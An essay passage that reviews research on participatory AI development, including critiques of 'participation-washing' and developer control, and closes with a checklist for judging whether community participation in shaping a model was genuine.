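In 2022, Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* about "participation-washing", in which a company presents cheap or free labour as inclusion. Peter and Devlin summarise the charge as communities doing the work but having no real influence on the design. They add that badly treated annotators tend to give the answers they think the client expects, so hiring a diverse group may not produce diverse data.

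Abeba Birhane and colleagues argued in *Power to the People?* (2022) that participation can empower communities but companies can also co-opt it, and that it matters who mainly benefits. Harini Suresh and colleagues made the more practical objection in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024) that a model which does almost everything gives participants nothing definite to decide. They suggested organising participation around particular fields, such as health care or journalism, where people know the stakes and several applications can share the results.

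Evidence from inside companies supports much of this. For *Going Public* (2023), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and outside experts about public participation at commercial AI laboratories. The interviewees thought participation was worthwhile, but described it as expensive, scattered across their companies and potentially exploitative. Companies also had no incentive to be open about it. Groves and colleagues concluded that participants had no power to make decisions and little lasting effect on the laboratories. The study was small and predates OpenAI's exercise, which was more open, although OpenAI still made every final decision.

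Developers can reply that they have to make the final decision because they are responsible for harm to everyone who uses the model. That is a good reason to reject a dangerous rule, but it doesn't explain why a community shouldn't decide what counts as respectful language about itself. Developers can also reply that consultation can be worthwhile without any transfer of power. In their 2023 study, Fernando Delgado and colleagues describe forms of participation ranging from collecting preferences to overturning power relations but, as Peter and Devlin note, avoid ranking them.

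These replies work for a developer that says plainly it is asking for advice. They don't help one that advertises shared control and then decides everything itself. An outsider can look for these signs that participation was real:

- Before collecting anything, the developer published which decisions were open and who would make them.
- It can name something it changed against its own first preference, and something it refused, with reasons.
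- Participants saw the final rules and could correct them before training.
- Somebody outside the company compared versions of the model with and without the community's data.
- The developer published results for the community separately, including the ones that showed no improvement.
- Complaints have led to dated fixes.
- The budget pays community members after the launch as well as before it.
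- The community can stop further use of its data, and the contract says how.

A small company may be unable to afford several of these, and a large one could arrange most of them for appearances. The change against the developer's own preference and the outside comparison are the hardest to fake, because the change requires the developer to give something up and the comparison can show that the data had no effect.
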